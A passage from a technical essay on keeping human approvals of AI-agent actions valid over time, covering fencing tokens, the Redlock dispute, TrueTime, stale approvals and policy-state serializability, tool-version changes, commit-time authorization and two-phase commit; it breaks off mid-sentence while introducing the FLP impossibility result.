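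Checking the lease again just before the write makes the failure less likely but can't rule it out, because the program can freeze between the check and the write (Kleppmann, 2016). Many languages occasionally halt a program to reclaim memory, and such halts have lasted for minutes. A program may also stop because it is waiting for a slow disk, other programs are using the processor, or somebody accidentally sent it a stop signal. Network delays can cause the same failure even if the session doesn't freeze. In one incident at GitHub, the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds, long enough for a request to arrive after its sender's lease had expired.

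### Fencing tokens

Kleppmann's remedy is a fencing token, a number that rises each time a lease passes to a new holder. The lease service gives session A the number 33 and session B the number 34, and each session includes its number in every request. The price database stores the highest number it has accepted and refuses anything lower. Session A's late request becomes:

```sql
UPDATE prices
SET amount = 400, fence = 33
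WHERE item = 'coffee-machine' AND fence <= 33;
```

By 14:12 session B has written 34 into the `fence` column, so the statement changes no rows and the price stays at $450. This works without session A detecting that its lease has expired or the database checking a clock.

This protection depends on the database having stored 34. If it had nothing to compare 33 with, it would set the price to $400. The same would happen if it kept 34 only in memory and lost it in a restart, or if session A's request reached a second copy of the database that had not yet received 34. As with the decision record, the comparison and the write must also be one indivisible step.

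After session B gets its lease but before it writes to the database, the highest stored number is still 33, so a late request from session A succeeds. The same problem can occur at every service the run uses, because a write to the price database does not send 34 to a payment service. Session B can prevent this by sending its number to every receiving service before it reads any state or takes any action. From then on, session A can't change anything that session B has read.

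Google's Chubby had a similar mechanism in 2006. Burrows reports that a team could protect an existing file server by adding two statements and one parameter. The client acquires a lock and sends the lock's acquisition count with each write, and the file server rejects any write whose count is lower than the current one. Chubby also offers a sequencer, a string containing the lock's name, the mode in which the client holds it, and a generation number that increases when the lock goes from free to held.

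The file server can check a sequencer in two ways. It can use its own Chubby cache to check whether the sequencer is still valid. This lets it refuse session A before session B has sent anything, but requires a continuing connection to Chubby. Or it can compare the sequencer with the most recent one it has received. This needs no connection to Chubby, but the server can't refuse session A until session B has sent something.

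Chubby's locks are advisory, so holding one does not prevent other programs from using the file. Burrows explains that the locks often protect resources in other services, and that Google would have had to modify those services extensively to enforce the locks. For servers that don't check sequencers, Chubby has a weaker alternative, which Whittaker's summary of the paper calls "hackier". Chubby makes clients wait for a set delay before one of them can acquire the lock again. This gives old requests time to arrive, but a request that takes longer than the delay still gets through.

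### The dispute over Redlock

Kleppmann's critique is about Redlock, a method for locking with Redis, an in-memory data store. A client asks five independent Redis nodes for a lock with a time limit, and holds the lock if a majority grant it soon enough.

Kleppmann distinguishes two reasons for using a lock. If the lock only prevents repeated work, such as looking up the same order twice, an occasional failure does little harm and a single Redis node is enough. If a failure would do real damage, Kleppmann recommends fencing tokens together with a system such as ZooKeeper, which uses a consensus protocol whose safety doesn't depend on timing. Redlock doesn't generate fencing tokens; it gives each lock a random value, which identifies the lock but doesn't show whether it is newer than another.

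The other objection is that a clock jump can let two sessions hold the lock at once. Suppose session A gets the lock from nodes 1, 2 and 3 but can't reach nodes 4 and 5. The clock on node 3 then jumps forward, so node 3 releases the lock early. Session B gets the lock from nodes 3, 4 and 5, and now both sessions have a majority. At the time, Redis measured expiry with the system clock, which an administrator or synchronisation software can move abruptly.

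antirez (2016), the name under which Redlock's designer Salvatore Sanfilippo writes, replied the next day. The two authors make different assumptions:

| Issue | Kleppmann | antirez |
|---|---|---|
| Clocks | May jump or be wrong by any amount, so safety must not depend on them | Need only measure a duration with limited error, such as 10%; careful administration prevents jumps |
| Delay while acquiring the lock | Can leave two clients with the same lock | A second clock reading reveals the delay, and the client gives up the lock |
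| Freeze after acquiring the lock | The receiving service must check a fencing token | Affects every lock that expires, and many services can't check tokens |

Antirez has the better argument about delays during lock acquisition. Redlock reads the clock before it contacts the nodes and again after they answer, and treats the lock as invalid if too much time has passed. The client in Kleppmann's example, which freezes while the answers are on their way, would fail this check.

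Sanfilippo partly conceded the point about clock jumps and promised to change Redis to a monotonic clock, which counts forward steadily even if somebody changes the time of day. Clients should also subtract 1–2% from the lock's term, according to *The Redlock Algorithm*, a later page on his domain. For a 30-second lock, that is up to 0.6 seconds. These precautions leave only a modest assumption about clocks, but Kleppmann objects that a lock which prevents real damage should not need it.

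Neither author disputes that a client can freeze after its last check. antirez suggests that the client write its random value to the resource when it starts work, and change the resource later only if that value is still there. This prevents two sessions from interleaving their work, but it wouldn't protect the coffee machine's price if session A froze before writing its value. At 14:12 session A would write its value over session B's, find it still there a moment later, and set $400. An ordered number would have prevented this, because the database could reject 33 as older than 34.

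antirez also argues that if a service can refuse outdated requests, it hardly needs a strong lock, and that people often need locks for things that can't refuse, such as an outside API or a machine that moves physical objects. This is a fair description of many agents' tools. It does not make a lock safe for such tools, though, since a frozen session can still act late on any of them. Kleppmann added a note acknowledging some good points in the reply but kept the original conclusions. In a later post, antirez took up the problem of generating always-increasing numbers with Redis, and accepted that such a system may have to stop when it can't reach a majority of its nodes.

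For an approval pipeline, whether the receiving service checks fencing tokens matters more than the choice between Redlock and ZooKeeper. Even a perfect lease service can't stop session A from acting after its lease expires if the receiving service doesn't check the token. If it does check, two sessions that both hold a lease do limited harm, as long as their tokens differ and the newer session has registered its own.

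### Clocks that report their own uncertainty

Most programs treat the clock's reading as exact, and a person has to estimate ε in advance. *Spanner* (Epstein, Fikes and colleagues, 2012) describes a worldwide Google database whose clock, TrueTime, instead returns an interval from the earliest to the latest possible current time.

According to lecture slides from Princeton University, Google's data centres have reference clocks based on GPS receivers and atomic clocks. Each machine starts with an uncertainty, ε, of 1 millisecond and adds 200 microseconds for every second since it last synchronised, so after 30 seconds ε is 1 + 6 = 7 milliseconds. A machine that loses contact with the reference clocks reports a wider and wider interval. The intervals are wrong if a clock drifts faster than the assumed rate, but the slides report that in a year of data, faulty processors were six times as common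 as faulty clocks.

With such intervals, the approval and payment services can remove the 2ε from the bound. The approval service sets the expiry to its earliest possible time plus τ, and the payment service refuses the grant once its latest possible time has passed the expiry. If both intervals contain the true time, the payment service can't accept the grant more than τ after issue, but it may refuse the grant up to 4ε early, which is 28 milliseconds if ε is 7 milliseconds. Two sessions can use the same method to keep their leases from overlapping. Session A stops when its latest possible time reaches the expiry, and session B starts once its earliest possible time has passed the expiry.

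Spanner uses the intervals to order transactions. It gives a transaction a timestamp, then waits until that time has certainly passed before finishing, which is called commit wait. If the shop kept its approvals in Spanner, a payment record created after the manager saw her withdrawal confirmed would have a later timestamp than the withdrawal. According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, greater uncertainty means a longer wait, so the database slows down when its clocks get worse. This is much safer than silently putting the two events in the wrong order.

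TrueTime can't prevent a session from freezing. Session A could read an accurate interval at 14:00:20, freeze, and send its request at 14:12, so the receiving service still has to check the request when it arrives.

### What fencing tokens don't cover

A fencing token shows only which session took over the run most recently. If session B skips the gate and sets a price nobody approved, the database will still accept the write because it carries token 34. The database, or a gateway in front of it, must separately check that the price was approved.

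The token also doesn't filter out duplicate requests from the current holder. A session makes many requests under one lease, so the receiving service has to accept the same number repeatedly. If session B retries a payment after a lost reply, both requests carry token 34, so the payment still needs its idempotency key.

A new number also doesn't show what the previous session did. Zhu and Wang use these numbers to keep old lease holders out, but never as evidence that an earlier action didn't happen, because the end of a lease doesn't undo a request that was already sent.

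The most serious practical limit is that many outside services have no field for a fencing token. A shop can put its own gateway in front of such a service and check the tokens there, but requests can still arrive out of order after they leave the gateway. A request with token 33 can pass the check, stall on its way to the payment provider, and arrive after a request with token 34. To prevent this, the gateway must know the definite outcome of each request before it forwards one from a newer session. If a reply never comes, the run has to stay blocked until somebody finds out whether the provider made the payment.

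## Facts that change while a person is deciding

An approval goes stale when the facts change after the person has looked at them. If this happens after a manager approves a refund, the payment can still be wrong even though one session carries it out exactly once and within its time limit.

Security researchers call this kind of gap time-of-check to time-of-use, or TOCTOU. Lilienthal and Hong's *Mind the Gap* (2025) is the first dedicated study of it in agents built on language models. They judged 56 of the 66 tasks in their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, potentially vulnerable. Their combined defences cut the share of executed runs with such a gap from 12% to 8%. Those gaps, between one tool call and the next, lasted under two seconds on average. A manager who takes four hours to decide leaves much more time for something to change.

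### A budget that two transfers share

Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, give a small example. A team may spend 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. One agent wants to transfer a credit from Alice's account, which needs a manager's approval, and another wants to transfer a credit from Bob's account, which doesn't. With a four-hour review, the day could go like this:

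| Time | Transfer from Alice's account | Transfer from Bob's account | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Passes the budget check (9 + 1 ≤ 10) and waits | | 9 |
| 11:00 | | Passes the same check and goes through | 10 |
| 14:00 | Manager approves, and it goes through | | 11 |

Both checks gave the right answer at the time, and the manager may have had good reasons to approve. The team has still overspent.

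The transfers from Alice's and Bob's accounts conflict because both change the team total, which the budget rule checked before allowing each transfer. A system that compares only the accounts debited misses this conflict and treats the transfers as independent, as if they could run in any order. In Peng and Wu's notation, W_B, the set of facts that Bob's transfer changes, overlaps R_A, the set of facts behind the decision on Alice's.

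Idempotency keys and fencing tokens don't help, since these are two different actions and neither session is out of date. A separate policy engine doesn't help either if the application looks up the total and passes it in as a number. The engine applies the rule correctly to the "9" it receives, but it can't stop the total from changing afterwards.

### Policy-state serializability

Peng and Wu define a condition, policy-state serializability, that rules out this failure. The policy state is their term for the facts the rules use, which here include the team's total and its limit. A set of completed operations meets the condition if they can be arranged in a single sequence where each decision is the one the rules would give on the facts immediately before it. The operations can overlap, as long as such a sequence can account for the results.

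Formally, let S_i be the policy state just before operation i in the sequence. Q_i reads the relevant facts from it, P_i applies the policy, and E_i is the effect. The decision must be

d_i = P_i(req_i, Q_i(S_i, req_i))

and the next state must be

S_{i+1} = E_i(S_i, req_i) if d_i = allow, and S_{i+1} = S_i if d_i = deny.

The sequence must also produce the same effects and final state as the real execution. If one operation finished before another began, it must come first in the sequence. Linearizability requires the same of a single record, but here each step includes a decision and its effect.

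The budget example fails this test because no sequence allows both transfers. If Alice's comes first, the total rises to 10 and the rule denies Bob's. If Bob's comes first, the rule denies Alice's.

A transfer waiting for review has no place in the sequence until the system finally allows or denies it. The definition therefore permits a system to deny Alice's transfer after the manager has approved it. The definition protects the budget but doesn't guarantee that the manager's decision will have any effect.

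Peng and Wu built a system called MasuGate to enforce the condition. Each service's developers declare named scopes for the facts that a rule reads and an effect changes. Both transfers in the example would declare the scope `team-budget:research`, so MasuGate would coordinate them even though they debit different accounts.

The proof treats each operation as happening at the moment its effect commits or the system records its denial. Any other effect that could change a fact behind the decision shares a scope with that operation. MasuGate must therefore have put the two in order, reserved the amount in question, or verified that the facts had not changed. The decision therefore matches what the rules would give at that moment. The argument fails if a developer leaves out a scope or an administrator edits the budget table directly.

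### Lock, recheck, hold or reserve

A system can handle a pending approval in four ways. It can lock everything until the manager answers. It can let other work continue and recheck the rules when she approves. It can lock only the affected resource, here the team's budget, and make its other users wait. Or it can reserve the one credit the transfer needs.

Peng and Wu tested each response with one transfer awaiting approval, one competitor for the same budget and 16 unrelated transfers:

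| Response | Approved transfer | Competitor | Unrelated transfers completed during the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock everything | Goes through | Can't overtake it | 0 of 16 |
| Recheck on approval | Denied, because the budget is used up | Goes through during the review | 16 of 16 |
| Hold the budget | Goes through | Waits for the decision, then denied | 16 of 16 |
| Reserve the credit | Goes through | Denied during the review | 16 of 16 |

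Reservation is an old database technique. A traditional lock on a record lasts as long as the transaction that took it, so a person who pauses mid-transaction blocks everyone else who needs the record. IMS Fast Path, an early alternative for busy quantities such as stock levels, used rechecking instead. It tested the quantity while the program ran and again when the program committed, and passing the first test did not guarantee passing the second.

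O'Neil (1986), in *The Escrow Transactional Method*, proposed setting the amount aside first. The database accepts a request only if the update can succeed at any later time, whichever other accepted updates go through and in whatever order. With one credit in escrow for Alice's transfer, the team's final total will be 9 or 10. Bob's transfer could bring it to 11, which is over the limit, so the database rejects his request. If the manager rejects Alice's transfer, the credit becomes available again. O'Neil already listed human interaction in the middle of a transaction among the method's benefits.

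The drawback is that the system may refuse Bob unnecessarily. If the manager later rejects Alice's transfer, the team ends the day with an unused credit, and Bob's agent has to ask again. A hold avoids this by making Bob wait for the manager's answer.

Reservation also needs something that the system can divide and set aside, such as money or stock. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives an example in which somebody approves payment of an invoice and the company then blocks the vendor. The company can't reserve a share of the vendor's good standing. It could freeze the vendor's status, but then an unpaid invoice would stop its own staff from blocking a fraudulent supplier. Rechecking is the right response here, because the company wants the approval to lapse once the vendor is blocked.

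### What the MasuGate experiments found

Peng and Wu tested the coordination methods on a PostgreSQL database with scripted operations and no language model, so their results don't show how often agents compete for the same budget.

In the main safety test, which involved no human review, 256 operations competed for a budget with room for 50. A simple check followed by a separate write let through 79.4 operations on average, and the policy engine Cedar let through 80.8 when the application supplied the total. A global lock, a hand-written transaction and both versions of MasuGate allowed exactly 50.

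A global lock is safe, but it is slow when the protected steps take time. With 10 milliseconds of work inside each protected step and 16 separate scopes, the global lock handled 52.7 operations per second, while MasuGate handled 86.4. When the protected work took no time, MasuGate's overhead made it about 13% slower than the global lock.

The next test used between 1 and 64 teams and 64 clients. One transfer in ten needed an approval that took one second. The table shows how many approvals lost their basis and what share of unrelated transfers finished within that second:

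| Response | Approvals invalidated | Unrelated work done, 2 to 8 teams | 16 teams | 64 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock everything | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recheck | 100% | 100% | 75.0% | 18.0% |
| Hold | 0% | 100% | 39.1% | 7.5% |
| Reserve | 0% | 100% | 56.2% | 12.4% |

Rechecking lost every approval because the test gave competitors time to spend each pending transfer's budget first. A team with plenty of money left would lose few approvals, or none. Holds and reservations preserved every approval, but less unrelated work finished in time when there were many teams. Peng and Wu attribute this to queues and database overhead in their prototype. Testing with a one-second review makes such delays look more significant than they would be with a four-hour review, but it greatly understates how long a competitor would wait behind a hold.

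Peng and Wu also compared MasuGate with two existing products, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit (AGT) and Omnigent, on a scripted purchasing process. Each of 256 workflows chose an item, passed checks on daily cost, team budget and stock, and then placed its order. A fifth of them needed approval. These are averages over five runs:

| System | Orders placed | Valid orders | Approvals created | Approvals that lost their basis |
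|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGT | 71.6 | 59.0 | 14.2 | 2.6 |
| Omnigent | 107.6 | 66.2 | 20.8 | 19.2 |
| MasuGate, recheck | 70.6 | 70.6 | 4.4 | 0 |
| MasuGate, reserve | 70.6 | 70.6 | 13.8 | 0 |

AGT has its own cost counter, which checks and charges in one step, and no user exceeded the daily cost limit in any of its runs. Its failures involved the team budget and the stock, which the application checked before a delay and changed after it. The comparison therefore tests one way of connecting a policy engine to a database, and a team that put AGT's check inside the database transaction might get better results. Peng and Wu also sent half the workflows to the same busy team and items, which made conflicts much more common than they would be in most companies.

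### Which changes should cancel an approval

The simplest rule is to cancel an approval after any change. GitHub's setting for dismissing stale code reviews comes close to this. Since the update described in GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023), the setting cancels an approval whenever there is a change in the merge base, the earlier version of the code that the proposal builds on. This happens even if the new base differs only in files unrelated to the proposal.

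A refund shows why so broad a rule is wasteful. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, consider an agent that may refund up to £100 and has proposed a refund of £80. While it waits for approval, any of these changes would give some record a new version number:

| Change during the wait | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Update the name and continue |
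| The limit falls to £90 | Continue |
| Somebody corrects the record to show no defect | Drop this refund and reconsider the case |
| The limit falls to £50 | Block the refund |
| Another worker issues the refund | Block the refund |

A prototype called ATR stores the conditions that justify a pending action and rechecks those that a change affects. In 210,000 simulated executions, a rule that started again after every version change discarded all 84,000 actions that were still justified. ATR kept all of them and released no unjustified action. The executions repeat only 15 different cases, and the researchers used the same rules to build the cases and mark the answers, so the results mainly confirm that the software works as intended.

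Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested the same trade-off on a real database with 16 infrastructure operations, such as restarting a job or granting somebody a role. They changed the data just before each action took effect, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes not, and compared three checks:

| The check refuses the action if | Harmless changes that led to a refusal | Actions completed safely, out of all attempts | Unforeseen hazards stopped |
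|---|---|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% | 3 of 5 |
| The target record has a new version | 80% | 38.1% | 3 of 5 |
| A stated condition is no longer true | 0% | 74.4% | 0 of 5 |

All three checks stopped every unsafe action that the stated conditions covered. On those cases, checking the conditions is best, because it is as safe as the other two checks and refuses no harmless action. However, the researchers chose the mixture of changes, so the 80% does not estimate what a company would experience.

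The last column covers five hazards that the researchers' conditions didn't mention. The condition check, though more precise, let all five through every time. The cruder checks stopped three, but only because the target record had changed. Checking conditions suits a team that is confident it has listed everything that matters. For a less confident team, a version check gives some protection against what it forgot, but makes more work for reviewers.

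To measure the effect of forgetting a dependency, Lyu and colleagues randomly removed the link between a fact and the one condition that depended on it in 1%, 5% and 10% of unsafe cases. ATR then wrongly allowed 0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97% of the unsafe cases.

None of the checks that Zheng and colleagues compared stopped the two hazards that depended on facts outside the target record. In one, an agent deletes a file just after another job has started to refer to it, and the reference is in a separate table. The other involves the team's budget, where the total isn't part of either account. When the delete command also searched for references, it found those already saved but missed every one that another process was saving at the same moment. Requiring both processes to lock the file's record first eliminated the error and added about 0.2 milliseconds to a typical deletion.

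The reliability of a version check also depends on where the version number comes from. When Zheng and colleagues compared the record's version with the number the model had written in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe change. Some models often wrote a different number from the one they were shown, and it sometimes happened to match the new version. When the check instead used the number the runtime had stored on reading the record, no decisions led to an unsafe change.

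### Reasons that no rule contains

These designs check written conditions, but a person may approve for reasons that nobody wrote down. A manager might approve the $500 refund because the order notes describe an upset customer who has waited weeks. If a colleague adds a note at noon that the customer would now prefer a replacement, the order is still eligible and the amount is still within the limit, so a condition check would let the refund through. The manager would probably want to know about the new note.

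*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti et al., 2026) proposes storing a fingerprint of the case record with each human decision. A shop could then treat everything on the approval page as relevant unless someone has marked it harmless. A changed note would send the refund back to the manager, but a changed display name wouldn't if display names had been marked harmless. The fingerprint can't cover what she learned from a phone call, but it covers more than the written rules do.

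The right response is less clear when a fact changes and then changes back. Suppose the refund limit falls from $500 to $50 at noon and returns to $500 at one o'clock. A check of current values at two o'clock finds nothing wrong. Under Bhadane and colleagues' rule, the noon change permanently cancels the system's permission to act, and the controller must decide again. Their rule is safer if somebody lowered the limit because they suspected fraud. If the change was a typing error, the system repeats work for no benefit, although it needn't involve the manager when the rules still allow the action.

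A system can also estimate how long an approval is likely to stay valid. *Approved Too Late* (2026) does this for software that adjusts itself while it runs, where the approver is a language model rather than a person. The method compares the approval's age with a limit based on the current safety margin and how quickly conditions have been changing. By the same logic, an approval would last longer for a team that has spent 2 of its 10 credits than for one that has spent 9. An estimate is a poor substitute for looking up a budget's total, but it could help with conditions that are hard to measure at the last moment.

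### A tool that changes while its call waits

The facts about a case can stay the same while the tool that will act on them changes. Pan and Hou's system saves the call's parameters, but the tool may interpret them differently four hours later.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found an example in GitHub's MCP server, which lets agents create code repositories. If a call gives only a name, version 1.4.0 creates a private repository and version 1.3.0 creates a public one. Suppose an agent prepares such a call under version 1.4.0 and, while it waits for permission, an engineer rolls the server back to version 1.3.0 because of an unrelated fault. The call is still valid and the approval still matches it, but the call now publishes the code.

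The researchers reproduced the problem with a hosted model and a made-up tool whose default recipient changed during the permission delay. All 12 calls that were awaiting permission when the default changed went to the new recipient. Comparing a tool's description before and after the delay wouldn't always reveal such a change. In two of the real tools that Kim and Kang examined, the relevant description stayed the same while the behaviour changed. One of them, DBHub, allowed a call to alter a database in read-only mode in one release and rejected the identical call in a later one.

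Writing out every default in the call removes part of the risk. If the request includes `private: true`, both versions of GitHub's server create a private repository, and the manager can see what she is approving. This works only for settings that appear as parameters, so it wouldn't have helped with DBHub.

Kim and Kang's own design, formation-consistent dispatch, records which version of the tool the agent had when it prepared the call. That version carries out the call if it is still available. At the time of preparation, the system may also record one replacement, provided that the replacement's effects on this particular call stay within what the call permits. It can use the replacement only after the original version has been retired. The condition is

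actual effects ⊆ predicted effects ⊆ permitted effects.

Software checks that the predicted effects fall within the permitted ones. The prediction comes from a profile that describes how the tool's code turns arguments into effects, and a person must make sure the profile covers everything the code can do.

They compared four policies on six approved calls that were waiting when version 1.4.0 was retired in favour of 1.3.0. Three calls said `private: true`, and three left the setting out:

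| Policy | Explicit calls completed | Calls without the setting completed | New approvals needed | Public repositories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original version only | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Reject the other version for all calls | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Accept the other version for all calls | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Check each call | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 | 0 |

Six calls are enough to show how the policies differ, since each outcome follows from the rules. Whether the design is practical depends more on how often somebody has to revise the profiles. Across 32 official releases of four tools, the profiles handled 29 without release-specific changes. The other three had rearranged their code and needed a person to look at them. The researchers selected releases around known changes in behaviour, so the proportion may differ for other tools.

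The delay is short compared with the time a human review takes. On one machine, recording the version added about 0.03 milliseconds and the final identity check added about 0.3 milliseconds. With the system spread over three cloud machines, a call took about 10 milliseconds longer, and under heavy load the system handled 63% as many requests as it did without the protection.

A company might reasonably find the design too strict, since it won't use even a safe replacement if somebody certifies it only after the agent has prepared the call. Kim and Kang accept that an organisation can instead approve any future version that stays within the permitted effects. Their rule is meant for cases where the approval covers who runs the code and with which credentials, as well as what the code does.

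### What each choice asks of the reviewer

Rechecking can waste a decision the manager has already made and require her to make another. Bhadane and colleagues compared a system that never rechecks with one that does, using 42 scripted cases with 43 proposed actions. With rechecking, harmful effects fell from 15 to 1, and the number of actions sent to a person rose from 5 to 14. The remaining harmful effect came from a change after the action had left the system. Most of the extra requests had a good reason, but in one case the system held an action because an amount had changed within the same approval limit, then allowed it.

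Defining relevance narrowly reduces repeat decisions. In five further cases with 10 to 20 irrelevant events each, checking the whole case record led to 74 new decisions and cancelled five valid permissions, while checking only the relevant facts led to no new decisions. Both versions found all 15 outdated approvals in the main set. The researchers wrote the cases themselves and listed the relevant facts in advance, and making that list is the difficult part in practice.

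Rechecking leads to many more repeat reviews when each review is slow. Suppose relevant changes arrive at random at an average rate of λ per hour, and each one cancels the pending approval. A review that takes T hours then succeeds with probability e^(−λT), so a request needs e^(λT) reviews on average. If a relevant change arrives every four hours on average, a one-hour review succeeds 78% of the time. A four-hour review succeeds 37% of the time, so a request needs 2.7 reviews on average. With eight-hour reviews, it needs 7.4.

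The agent can add to the manager's workload by proposing the same action again after a refusal. Zheng and colleagues gave models different explanations after blocking an action that was no longer safe to carry out. The models tried again in 48.2% of cases when they were told only that the version had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of the data, and in 1.6% when the message included the failed condition and its current value. If each attempt produces an approval request, a clearer error message saves the manager a lot of work.

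Holds and reservations keep the manager's decision valid, but her delay limits what other people can spend. If she leaves on Friday afternoon with one request unanswered, a hold on the team's budget stops all the team's spending until Monday. A reservation blocks only the requested amount, but reservations accumulate. If two $500 refund requests arrive every hour and each waits four hours, eight are pending on average and $4,000 is unavailable. If the manager rejects half of them, about $2,000 of that is set aside for refunds that will never be issued.

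A deadline prevents an absent manager from tying up the money indefinitely, because the system can release the reservation in the same step that expires the request. For facts that nobody can reserve, the manager can state a condition on the approval page, such as "approve if the customer still wants a refund". The system can then recheck that condition without asking her again, as long as the answer is in its records.

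## Checking the approval and carrying out the action together

Suppose the shop's agent has prepared a new checkout page and the manager approves its deployment. Five minutes later she learns of a pricing problem and withdraws the approval. The file hasn't changed. The deployment service compares the file's fingerprint, version and destination with those in the request. They match, so it publishes the page.

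Checking the file again can't prevent this, because only the permission changed. Santos-Grueiro proposes a broader condition, commit-time authorization: at the commit point, at least one complete and current justification must cover the exact effect. A justification has up to five parts:

| Part | In the deployment |
|---|---|
| A live approval | The manager has not withdrawn it, and it has not expired |
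| Current conditions | The file is still the version she approved |
| Finished prerequisites | The required tests have ended |
| A match with the exact action | The service is about to send this file to this server |
| A valid route | Nobody has cancelled the branch of the run that makes the request |

Different services usually hold these facts. The approval service records the withdrawal, the file store records the version, and the agent's runtime tracks whether the branch is still active. Santos-Grueiro's software, CommitGate, collects signed statements from each of them and looks for one complete justification. That result is provisional because the manager may withdraw her approval a moment later. The receiving service therefore has to check again in the same indivisible step that makes the change.

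### Two approvals that authorise nothing

Checking each part separately can authorise a change that nobody currently approves. Suppose an agent wants to update a support ticket. The manager gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. Somebody then edits the ticket, creating version 8, and the manager gives approval 4 for that version. She later withdraws approval 4 but forgets to withdraw approval 3.

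| | Is the approval live? | Is its ticket version current? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3, for version 7 | Yes | No |
| Approval 4, for version 8 | No | Yes |

Checking each condition separately across all the approvals lets the update through, because one approval is still live and another is for the current version. No single approval meets both conditions, so checking them together on each approval would block the update. Better signatures or fresher data wouldn't fix the separate checks, because their results are already genuine and up to date.

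In logical notation, the safe rule is

∃J ∀s: justification J satisfies part s

and the faulty one is

∀s ∃J: justification J satisfies part s.

CommitGate enforces the safe rule by having each service sign its statement together with the identifier of one justification, and rejecting any set of statements whose identifiers differ. A machine-checked proof shows that an accepted update then has a live approval given at the current version, provided that no service reuses an identifier and each justification names the version current when the approval was given. Santos-Grueiro found this mixing of justifications only in constructed cases, so nobody knows how often it happens in real systems. A shop can avoid it more simply by storing the ticket's version in the approval record.

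One complete justification is enough, even if another has lapsed. If the manager and her deputy both approve version 8 and she then withdraws hers, his approval still authorises the update. That suits a shop where either of them may decide alone. A shop that wants a withdrawal to act as a veto has to add "nobody has objected" to the conditions.

### When one database holds both

The check is easy when the approval and the thing it governs are in the same database. The shop's prices are an example. A transaction groups several writes so that, as Gray (1981) defined it in *The Transaction Concept*, either all of them happen or none do, and the result survives a crash. Suppose the manager has approved a price of $450, and the price record was at version 7 when she did:

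```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE approvals SET status = 'used'
WHERE request_id = 'r51' AND status = 'approved'
  AND item = 'coffee-machine' AND amount = 450 AND item_version = 7;
-- roll back unless this changed exactly one row
UPDATE prices SET amount = 450, version = 8
WHERE item = 'coffee-machine' AND version = 7;
-- roll back unless this changed exactly one row
COMMIT;
```

If the manager withdraws her approval at the same moment, only one of the two writes to `approvals` can succeed, as with any compare-and-set, and the price changes only if the session's write succeeds. If the database crashes before the commit, neither change is saved, so the approval is still available for another attempt.

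A plain read of the approval followed by the price update would not be equivalent, even inside a transaction. By default, many databases let another transaction change the approval row after it is read and before the first transaction ends.

Santos-Grueiro compared such designs on three small systems, each with four authorised and four unauthorised changes. Rechecking the resource just before the write let through 9 of the 12 unauthorised changes, including all three in which the authority disappeared between the check and the write. A receiving service that checked everything in the same step as the write let none through, with or without CommitGate in front of it. Every design carried out all 12 authorised changes. The safety comes from the receiving service checking and writing in one indivisible step, which an organisation with one database can do without a separate product.

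### Two-phase commit for a refund

A refund is harder, because the approval is in one database and the money in another. Two-phase commit is the classic way to make both change or neither. Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, cite Jim Gray's 1978 notes on database operating systems for it. Suppose the shop runs its own payment service, which can take part. A third program, the coordinator, starts once the manager has approved:

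1. The coordinator asks both services to prepare.
2. The approval service checks that the approval is live and covers this refund. It locks the approval so that nobody can withdraw it, writes "prepared" to disk and replies.
3. The payment service checks the account, sets aside $500, writes "prepared" to disk and replies.
4. When the coordinator has both replies, it writes "commit" to its own disk. The refund is now certain, although no money has moved.
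5. The coordinator tells both services to commit. The approval service marks the approval as used, the payment service pays, and both release their locks.

Either service may refuse until it has prepared. After that, it must follow the coordinator's decision. If a service refuses or takes too long, the coordinator aborts and both services release whatever they hold.

| What crashes, and when | On its disk | What happens |
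|---|---|---|
| Either service, before it prepares | Nothing | The coordinator gets no reply and aborts |
| Either service, after it prepares | "Prepared" | It restarts with its lock in place and asks the coordinator for the decision |
| The coordinator, before it decides | No decision | Prepared services wait; the coordinator restarts and aborts |
| The coordinator, after it writes "commit" | "Commit" | Prepared services wait; the coordinator restarts and tells them to commit |
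| The coordinator, after it tells only the approval service | "Commit" | The payment service waits, unless it can learn the decision from the approval service |

None of these cases ends with the payment service paying and the approval service recording a withdrawal. The exchange normally takes milliseconds if the manager decides before it begins. If the coordinator started the exchange first and then waited four hours for her decision, the $500 would be locked for those four hours.

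### Why the services may have to wait

If the coordinator crashes, a prepared service has to wait until it learns the decision, because the coordinator may have crashed before deciding or just after writing "commit". If the payment service aborts when the decision was "commit", the shop has used up an approval without paying the refund. If it commits when the decision was "abort", it pays a refund after the approval service has released the approval, which the manager may since have withdrawn.

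Skeen (1981), in *Nonblocking Commit Protocols*, calls this blocking. In Skeen's example, the coordinator and a second site both crash after a third has voted. The second site may have received "commit" and acted on it, or one of the two may have aborted. The third site can't find out which, so it must keep its database locks until one of the others recovers. In the shop, the locks would hold both the $500 and the approval. If the manager clicked "withdraw", the approval service could neither accept nor refuse the withdrawal, so her screen could accurately show only "withdrawal pending".

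Skeen proved that a protocol avoids blocking exactly when it meets two conditions:

- No participant can be in a state where, as far as it knows, another may have committed and another may have aborted.
- No participant can have committed while another doesn't yet know that everyone voted yes.

Two-phase commit breaks both conditions, because a service that has voted yes and is waiting may face either outcome. Skeen adds a state between voting and committing, in which every participant learns that the vote was unanimous before anyone acts on it. The guarantee assumes that the network never fails and that it reliably reports which machines have crashed. Real networks can't always do this. If a broken cable separates two working services, each may conclude that the other has crashed and finish the refund differently.

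### What the FLP result forbids

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that part of this difficulty is unavoidable. Their result, known as FLP, applies to systems with no limit on how slow a process or message may be, and no way to tell a slow process from a dead one. In such a system, no deterministic protocol can guarantee that the processes reach a common decision if a single process may stop, even when the network delivers every message exactly once.

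The proof shows how a system can stay undecided forever:

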